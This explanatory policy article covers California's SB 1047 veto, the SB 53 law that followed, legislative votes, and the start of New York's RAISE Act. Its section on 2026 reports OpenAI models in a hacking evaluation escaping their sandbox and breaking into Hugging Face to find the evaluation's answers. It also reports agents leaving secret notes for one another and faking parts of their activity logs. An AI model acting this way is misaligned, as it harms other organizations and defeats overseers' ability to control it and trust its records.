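Newsom presented himself as undecided. He said he had stood backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. With a bill like this, he said, "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). On the day he spoke at Dreamforce, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket lowered the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz,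 who supported the bill on his blog thezvi.

### Lobbying the governor

The opponents had better access to Newsom. They hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to him, according to White and Korte (2024) in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. One of these lobbyists was Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant who worked for a16z, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, also fought the bill. He owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had taken different positions on it.

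Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that total also covers dozens of other policies, and the period ended two months before the bill reached Newsom. Democrats in Congress also had personal access to him. Pelosi was close to him, and a Roll Call photograph shows Lofgren sitting with him at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after she asked him to veto the bill.

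Supporters relied more on large numbers of people and on famous backers. In September, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office to urge him to sign the bill, and over 7,000 signed a petition from Accountable Tech, a nonprofit critical of large technology companies, according to the sponsors' joint statement. Unions of food workers and ironworkers joined SEIU and SAG-AFTRA in support. The Chamber of Progress responded to the Hollywood letter with an AI-generated rock song that included the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley".

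Public opinion seems to have favored the bill. The AI Policy Institute ran another poll, writing the question with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, and presenting each side's arguments in random order. Mowshowitz reported that 62 percent supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities in support among Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent). This poll was much fairer than the earlier ones, and its result was close to the institute's July figure. Few voters were likely to choose a governor based on this issue, but Newsom had little reason to fear that signing the bill would lose him votes.

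### The AI bills he signed

Newsom's office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, although *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists 18. Several dealt with deepfakes and digital copies of performers. One required health care providers to tell patients when they used AI to write messages about their care. Another limited how health insurers could use AI to decide whether treatment was necessary.

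Two of the new laws put duties directly on AI developers. SB 942 dealt with identifying AI-generated content. Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against SB 1047, wrote AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about their training data. Mowshowitz pointed out that AB 2013 made no exception for open models. Newsom was therefore willing to impose some disclosure requirements on the open-source developers he had worried about at Dreamforce.

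On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through events that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying threats to the energy sector with help from frontier developers, and Newsom told it to study water the next year and communications after that. SB 896 overlapped with SB 1047 in subject but assigned the work to a state agency. None of the 18 bills required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

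### The argument of the veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same figure, which they attributed to a Forbes list, to argue that the veto would set back AI safety worldwide. The figure shows how much the state had at stake, but it is a poor guide to how many companies the bill would have burdened, because most AI start-ups do not spend $100 million training a model.

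Newsom then asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Under SB 1047, cost and computing power determined which developers had to test their models, and the risks they found helped determine whether they could release them. A state cannot know the actual risks of a model that nobody has tested, so it needs a simple way to decide which models to test first. Newsom did not suggest a better way. He had just signed a law on election deepfakes that applied only to platforms with at least one million users in California, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also has a computing threshold.

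Newsom then argued, more convincingly, that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A model trained mainly on biological data, for example, might cost far less than $100 million and still help someone design a pathogen. Developers can also use a method called distillation to train a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives it some of the large model's abilities at a much lower cost.

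Newsom added that "adaptability is critical", and the bill was weak on this point because no agency could have lowered its $100 million floor. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had offered this as a reassurance, writing that only "future legislative action" could alter the floor. The rule that protected start-ups would also have kept the state from responding quickly to a cheap but dangerous model. However, the Legislature could have fixed this with an amendment, and the veto left developers with no duty to test models of any size.

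Newsom also warned that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This was the weakest part of his veto message. Almost every safety law, including the ones he had just signed, covers only part of a danger, and he gave no evidence that Californians would become less careful. SB 1047 would have made developers publish how they tested for catastrophic harm, which seems at least as likely to alarm people as to reassure them.

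Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was misleading, because the main duties fell on the developer and mostly came before release. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no new duties. The developer might have passed on some of the cost of complying, but this would probably have been small for a model that had already cost $100 million.

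In the second half of the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He accepted more of the supporters' case than Lofgren, who doubted that the catastrophic risks had much scientific support. Newsom's position is hard to reconcile with his veto, because the core of SB 1047 was a compulsory safety protocol backed by penalties.

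Newsom thought the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning measurements of how models' abilities were changing and projections of where they would lead. Such analysis is sensible before setting detailed technical standards, but SB 1047 mostly left developers to write their own protocols, and the tests it required would have produced some of the missing evidence. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd". He could point to the scientists who had supported it, though their support was not a substitute for measurements.

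Finally, Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave AI's national security risks to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress". This sets him apart from Lofgren and OpenAI and is strong evidence against the jurisdiction explanation in his case. That same weekend, he vetoed another Wiener bill, which would have required new cars to alert speeding drivers, partly because federal law already regulated vehicle safety, according to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*. He could have made a similar argument against SB 1047 but chose not to.

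### Regulating uses or regulating models

In his veto message, Newsom leaned toward regulating AI by use, which has considerable advantages. The same model can write a birthday poem or help run a power grid, and only the second needs close supervision. A hospital or utility that installs a system knows what could go wrong there, while the model's developer may not know it is being used there. Regulators of medicine and energy already understand those fields. Rules on uses also apply regardless of a model's training cost, so they would cover the small models that worried Newsom.

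They also put responsibility closer to the person who causes the harm. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that holding developers liable for other people's changes to a model was like banning "the raw materials that might be used to produce something dangerous". Surman wanted California to regulate AI but objected to where the bill put the burden.

Supporters answered that this approach works for hospitals, which can apply for approval and submit to inspections, but not for terrorists planning a biological attack, who will do neither. Mowshowitz argued that a sufficiently capable general model can quickly be put to almost any purpose, and that nobody can enforce limits on its use once its weights are public. Before then, only the developer can look for the danger. This is a stronger version of Anthropic's argument about laptop makers.

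General abilities have tended to improve as developers spend more on training, so the first general model able to give serious help with an attack will probably be among the most expensive of its time. This explains why the bill started with the largest models. Distillation may later bring the same ability to cheaper models, but testing the largest ones would at least give the state and other developers some warning. This argument answers Newsom's point about small general models fairly well, but not his point about specialized ones, which may never have had a large predecessor.

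The two approaches suit different harms, and California could have used both. Rules on use are better for an insurer's decision to refuse treatment, and rules on development are better for a model that could help someone make a weapon. SB 1047 dealt only with the second kind of harm, so it is odd to fault it for ignoring the setting in which a company deploys a model.

Rules on use can also be more burdensome. Although Ball opposed SB 1047, he warned that such rules could spread to every business that used AI. As an example, he said an order from Newsom already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

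Newsom did not consistently favor strict rules on risky uses of AI, though he may have had good reasons in each case. He signed the 2024 bills on health care. But just before vetoing SB 1047, he vetoed for the second year running a bill requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, a clear case of AI in a high-risk setting. In 2025 he vetoed a bill to keep companies from offering children AI companions that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. According to Tech Policy Press, he thought its restrictions were too broad. LAist reported that a bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing and school admissions was delayed that September to allow more talks with him and more than 70 opponents.

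### A broader bill or a weaker one

Readers of Newsom's veto message disagreed about what he wanted. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) attributes the veto to over-breadth in its headline, but its first sentence reports that he found the bill "insufficiently broad". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

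Newsom's two criticisms can both be right. If size is a poor measure of risk, a law based on it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Newsom's ideal law would then cover more models but impose lighter requirements on the safe ones. His veto message is more logically consistent than Wiener suggested.

Newsom's objection that the bill covered only expensive models is much less convincing as a guide to what he would have signed. Twelve days earlier, he had worried that the bill would discourage open-source developers, many of them small. A bill that also covered cheap models would have worried those developers far more. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to suppose that a lower threshold would have won Newsom's signature, and he found almost nobody on either side who took that part of the veto message at face value.

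Pelosi did not read Newsom's veto message as a call for broader rules. Within an hour she thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that Newsom had just criticized the bill for exempting small models, and said California Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to coordinate. In practice Newsom was asking for a weaker bill, at least for the largest developers. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, supports that reading.

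### Reactions and the expert group

Most companies that had opposed the bill were pleased. Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with him and the federal government. OpenAI offered to work with California lawmakers on "deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. That list left out the catastrophic risks the bill was about. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, praised the governor for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised Newsom's leadership. Lofgren also commended Newsom and shared his wish for rules based on empirical data.

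Anthropic's reaction was more tactful than the sponsors'. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the bill imperfect but "a promising first step", welcomed Newsom's interest in the problem and promised to seek a consensus the next year. Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety accused many opponents of spreading misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought amendments had made the bill mostly symbolic, but he told KQED's *California Blinks* that the veto would teach companies they could cause chaos without having to fix it.

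Wiener said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was an exaggeration, since tort law still applied, as he himself had argued in July. According to Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, California lost the power to make companies test beforehand, as well as yearly audits that might have helped establish what reasonable care meant. Without these, companies would make their own judgments and courts would review them after an accident.

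Wiener made a more serious complaint to KQED, saying that he had met with a16z, Stanford professors and the large technology companies, but that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the Legislature. By contrast, Newsom wrote that his office had proposed several rounds of amendments to the driverless-truck bill. If Wiener's account is right, Newsom either had no settled view of SB 1047 before it passed or did not think amendments could save it.

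When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics would help develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, starting with an analysis of frontier models, which he thought the bill lacked. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing and data science, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Kohler and Klaus worked. Newsom also promised to work with the Legislature in its next session.

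Li's appointment annoyed the sponsors because she had campaigned against the bill and had recently founded an AI company. Teri Olle told White and Korte that it made her doubt anything meaningful would come of the effort. Li replied that if founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the large companies that had always had the most influence. That was fair, but it doesn't explain why Newsom left out the bill's best-known academic supporters, such as Stuart Russell, who taught at the same university as Chayes. Olle turned out to be too pessimistic, because the group's June 2025 report became a basis for SB 53.

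### Why the Legislature did not override the veto

The Senate had passed the bill with enough votes for an override, but the Assembly had fallen six short. The Assembly Democrats who had not voted in August were numerous enough to make up the difference. But members who had avoided opposing the technology companies were unlikely to oppose both the companies and their own governor.

Timing also made an override harder. Legislators had already gone home and would have had to call themselves back from recess before the two-year session ended on November 30, according to *Considering vetoed bills in California* (Micheli, 2025). The leaders of the two houses would have had to organize an override, and both declined to tell CalMatters when they might consider overriding a veto. By 2023, governors had issued more than 8,700 vetoes since the last successful override, according to The American Prospect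 (2023).

Even Wiener did not press for an override. He told CalMatters that the Legislature should be willing to override a governor occasionally, but he did not ask for one even on his drug-cost bill, which had much broader support than SB 1047. The lack of an override is therefore very weak evidence of what Democratic legislators thought of Newsom's decision.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The best-supported explanation for the veto is that Newsom was worried about California's economy, because he said so. He talked about competitiveness at Dreamforce and mentioned the state's AI companies near the top of his veto message. The state also had a budget problem. It relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that technology drives "the most pronounced swings" in that revenue. This fits the explanation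 that Democrats' positions depended on the office they held, since a legislator from San Francisco could vote for the bill and leave the governor to worry about the deficit.

Investors do not seem to have expected the bill to do much damage to the technology industry. Mowshowitz noted that the share prices of Nvidia and other large technology companies hardly moved on September 17, when the bill's chances fell sharply, or on the first trading day after the veto. Share prices are only a rough test, because other news moves them too and most start-ups are not publicly traded. Newsom may have disagreed with investors, or thought even a small risk to the economy too large.

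Industry pressure probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of his own views. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had each given over $100,000 to help him fight a recall. But he had known such people since the 1990s, and Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, so lobbyists did not have to convert him. He had also defied the industry on other subjects. In 2024, he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children despite objections from the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

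It is also plausible that Newsom sincerely believed the bill was bad policy. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he complained that governments were too slow to adopt new technology, and his vetoes of the driverless-truck bills fit that outlook. It is hard to believe, though, that he rejected SB 1047 because it covered too few models. He does not seem to have raised that objection in his public remarks in September. He did raise a concern about open-source developers, but it does not appear in the veto message.

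The evidence that presidential ambition influenced Newsom's veto is weaker. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone who might run for president. This is a reasonable but unproven account of Newsom's incentives. Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee, so any Newsom campaign was years away, and signing a popular bill might have helped him with voters.

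Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that Newsom may simply have been cautious. Few people in Sacramento could predict what SB 1047 would do, many in the industry had called it dangerous, and a veto may have looked safer. Cutler also described him as "actually quite risk-averse". Caution would explain why he accepted much of Wiener's argument but still refused to sign, since the expert group gave him another year before he had to decide.

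## SB 53, the California law that passed in 2025

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener on frontier models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the state about certain accidents. It does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation. But Newsom also said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

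### How Wiener and Newsom reached agreement

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, he started with the parts of SB 1047 that hardly anyone had attacked. Until July, the bill consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and the CalCompute cluster, both of which Lofgren had praised. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it.

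In June, the expert group that Newsom had announced with his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its motto was "trust but verify". The group argued that the state should let companies design their own precautions, since they know far more about their models than it does, but should also get enough information to check what they tell it. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety testing and security and report accidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage independent risk assessments. It considered computing power a useful way to decide which models to cover, preferably combined with other measures. It did not endorse any bill.

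On July 9 Wiener expanded SB 53 to require published safety protocols and incident reports. He said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that these requirements drew on the group's recommendations. This was good tactics, because Newsom would have found it awkward to call the requirements unscientific. He had commissioned the advice himself, and one of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, perhaps the best-known academic critic of SB 1047.

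Wiener also negotiated with the governor this time, after complaining in 2024 that Newsom's office had not engaged with him. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he said the aim was a law that would make a real difference and that Newsom would accept.

Legislators made concessions in a series of late amendments. The July version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that requirement at the beginning of September. On September 5 they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and made companies' risk assessments of their internal model use confidential,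 according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025). These changes followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

The bill followed the expert group's recommendations on disclosure, accident reporting and whistleblower protections, but not on independent assessment.

### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

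| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required. The developer must follow whatever it publishes |
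| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel |
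| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor | None |
| Shutdown | The developer had to be able to shut down copies under its control | No duty |
| Liability | The state could seek damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care | No duty of care. The state can penalize a developer that breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of computing, and 30 percent for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
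| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it, if funded | The same, with a report due by January 1, 2027 |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both required companies to publish a safety document. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's protocol too weak and held the company responsible for the harm that followed, but a company complies with SB 53 even if the framework it publishes and follows is weak. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. ARI objected that the state has no systematic way to check and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

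The maximum penalty under SB 53 is about a tenth of what a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost the developer of a $100 million model. It equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A penalty that small deters violations mainly through bad publicity.

The whistleblower rules became weaker in a less obvious way. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a danger may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) objects mainly to this narrowing. An engineer who doesn't qualify would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws, which help little when the danger breaks no law.

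SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener, who opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, was willing to preempt local ones. The two positions are consistent if the state is the lowest level of government that can regulate these risks competently, but they show that he had no general objection to uniform rules.

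### The computing threshold

In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by cost and computing power. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law dropped the $100 million minimum for training costs and added the $500 million revenue test for most duties.

A company's revenue is an even worse measure of how dangerous its model is than the model's training cost. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the most powerful models in the world and be exempt from most of SB 53, although SB 1047 would have covered it. Neither bill would cover the small, specialized models that Newsom had warned about.

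Newsom had also written in his veto message that "adaptability is critical". SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's computing threshold on its own from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom had also favored looking at how people use AI, but SB 53 regulates the development of models, which Latham & Watkins contrasted with Colorado's law on high-risk uses.

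Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 can reasonably be defended. If a model's size is only a rough guide to its risk, the state will sometimes regulate the wrong models, and requiring a document does less harm in those cases than imposing liability. But this defense implies that the main problem with SB 1047 was what it required of the companies it covered, and that its size threshold was at most a secondary problem, which Newsom could have asked Wiener to change.

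### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The *Journal* does not list members' parties, but the 20 members who voted against a transportation bill earlier that evening were the chamber's 20 Republicans.

| | Yes | No | Not voting | Yes, among those who voted | Yes, among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
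| Democrats (60) | 55 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Republicans (20) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 36% | 20% |
| Party gap | | | | 64 points | 72 points |

On SB 1047, the gap between the parties had been 69 points among members who voted and 62 among all members. The fall from 69 to 64 isn't meaningful, because again only 11 Republicans voted. The rise from 62 to 72 is more informative. Republican support rose slightly, but Democratic support rose more, from 74 to 92 percent of the caucus. SB 53 closed most of the split among Democrats, but the parties remained about as far apart as before.

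The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, with three senators not voting. Some accounts attribute that total to the Assembly. LegiScan's totals fit a party-line vote, with 29 of the 30 Democrats in favor and eight of the ten Republicans against. That would make the gap between the parties 100 points among senators who voted, up from zero in May. As with SB 1047, Republican senators did not object until the bill put serious duties on companies and came back for its final vote.

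Four of the seven Assembly Democrats who had voted against SB 1047 were still in the Assembly when it voted on SB 53. Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia voted yes this time, and Jasmeet Bains did not vote. Tasha Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen and Sharon Quirk-Silva, who were present in 2024 but did not vote, also voted yes. Corey Jackson again did not vote.

Three Democrats who had supported SB 1047, Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos, did not vote on SB 53. McKinnor also missed the bills immediately before and after it, so she was probably out of the room. Gabriel and Ramos voted on both of those bills. They may have had doubts about SB 53, or they may have been busy late at night near the end of a session, and the bill had enough votes to pass without them.

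The Republican Diane Dixon switched from no to yes. None of the three Republicans who had signed the letter that May defending California's right to regulate AI voted for the bill. Carl DeMaio voted no, and Juan Alanis and Joe Patterson did not vote.

### Companies, sponsors and House Democrats

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. A newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the California Legislature's final analysis. Anthropic, which had never quite endorsed SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It still preferred federal rules but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

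OpenAI lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European safety rules as complying with California's. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta responded favorably. Google said much less in public than it had about SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz said the law showed some consideration for start-ups but repeated its main objection from 2024, that the state should not regulate how companies develop AI. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, also opposed SB 53.

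Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of some companies and lobbies that had fought SB 1047. If he had simply done what the industry wanted, he would have vetoed SB 53 as well. But the companies were less united than in 2024 and had less to lose, so they fought less hard. He could sign the bill without provoking the warnings of an exodus that SB 1047 had drawn.

The nine House Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 do not seem to have campaigned against its successor, SB 53. Pelosi, Khanna and Bera defended it in the November letter opposing federal preemption.

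### A better bill or a less demanding one

SB 53 can be defended as the better bill because it addresses objections raised to SB 1047 in 2024. Lofgren had said that tests of dangerous abilities were too immature to support legal duties, and SB 53 does not make companies liable for what their tests miss. Li and Mozilla had worried about developers who publish their models' weights, and SB 53 does not hold those developers responsible for what others do to the copies. The law also lets the state gather evidence before it commits to further regulation. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", which is close to what Newsom had asked for when he said SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

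Several of the late changes don't fit this account. Nobody needs better science to decide whether a contractor may report a danger, or whether the maximum penalty should be $1 million or $10 million. Auditing whether a company has followed its own protocol doesn't discourage anyone from publishing model weights. The expert group had recommended independent assessment, and Lofgren had supported strong whistleblower protections, so legislators weakened the bill in places where its most serious critics had not asked them to. These changes made the law cheaper and less risky for the companies.

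The political situation had also changed. Donald Trump was president, and in July 2025 the Senate had stopped an attempt to block state AI laws. A Democratic governor had more reason to show that California could regulate AI than he had under Joe Biden, which may have helped the bill regardless of its contents.

The two readings overlap, since a law that regulates only as far as the evidence supports will require less than SB 1047 did. But SB 53's threshold has the same flaw Newsom had emphasized in his veto message, and he signed the bill with much lighter duties. That suggests the duties mattered most to him. Still, the September concessions may not all have been necessary. The July version already had no duty of care or shutdown rule, and Newsom might have signed it with the audits and the larger penalty left in.

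### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its first big test came that summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that the results would be accurate. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated system whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, might have the answers to the evaluation. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation, KQED reported.

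OpenAI disclosed the hack, though SB 53 did not require it to. According to KQED, the duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The September 2025 amendment that limited some categories to actual harm probably widened this gap. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and not to the public, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

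At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow of that office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which are copies of its models working on their own, had found a message board where they left one another secret notes, and 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee and had presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published an account of the law's failure in September.

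The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, since the state could not use thousands of reports about stolen passwords. But in this case AI models had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, which is much closer to what the law's authors feared than an ordinary breach. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained access to other organizations without permission, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

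Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about the reporting requirement. The bill defined a safety incident to include a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed the increase in risk, but they would have had to do so within 72 hours.

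It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI thought its sandbox was secure, and a court might have agreed that it had taken reasonable care. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, emphasized audits instead. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the hack, but only on OpenAI's terms. They could study 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own protocol, which is close to what the two groups agreed not to examine. California returned to audits in its 2026 legislation.

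Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered criticism of the 2024 veto by pointing to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might give the public "a false sense of security", a criticism that applied at least as well to SB 53 after the hack. But Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

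On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In 2024, it had told Wiener that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. The new request shows that OpenAI's preference for federal rules had limits, though its earlier argument could still have been sincere, since Congress had passed nothing in the meantime.

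The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle to pay for safeguards OpenAI already had. This charge of regulatory capture is weaker here than it was in 2024, because the main duties will not reach most start-ups as long as they apply only above $500 million in revenue.

A second dispute concerned what OpenAI had published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that the company had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on the loss of human control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, SB 53 made breaking that commitment a violation of state law, as intended. But an outside group noticed the omission,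 as ARI had predicted, and a company that had promised less would not have been in violation. Over time this could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that his office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. Enforcing SB 53 will require such people, because someone has to compare a company's actions with hundreds of pages of its own technical commitments.

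The most detailed assessment of the law's first year, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is sympathetic, calling SB 53 "a critical first step". It recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several of the writers had a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Their view that verification still needed work is more telling because of these ties.

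Most of the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 declined to comment on the hack or did not reply to Mission Local. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna, who still preferred federal regulation, blamed the hack on reinforcement learning, a method of training models with rewards, and wanted an AI Safety Institute to oversee it. Congress had not created such a regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws passed by New York and Illinois that also rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

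## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started as a bill much like SB 1047 but became a law much like SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, sponsored it. Both houses of the Legislature, where Democrats hold large majorities, passed it on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it on December 19, after legislators agreed to pass amendments in 2026 that would weaken it.

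### The bill that reached Hochul

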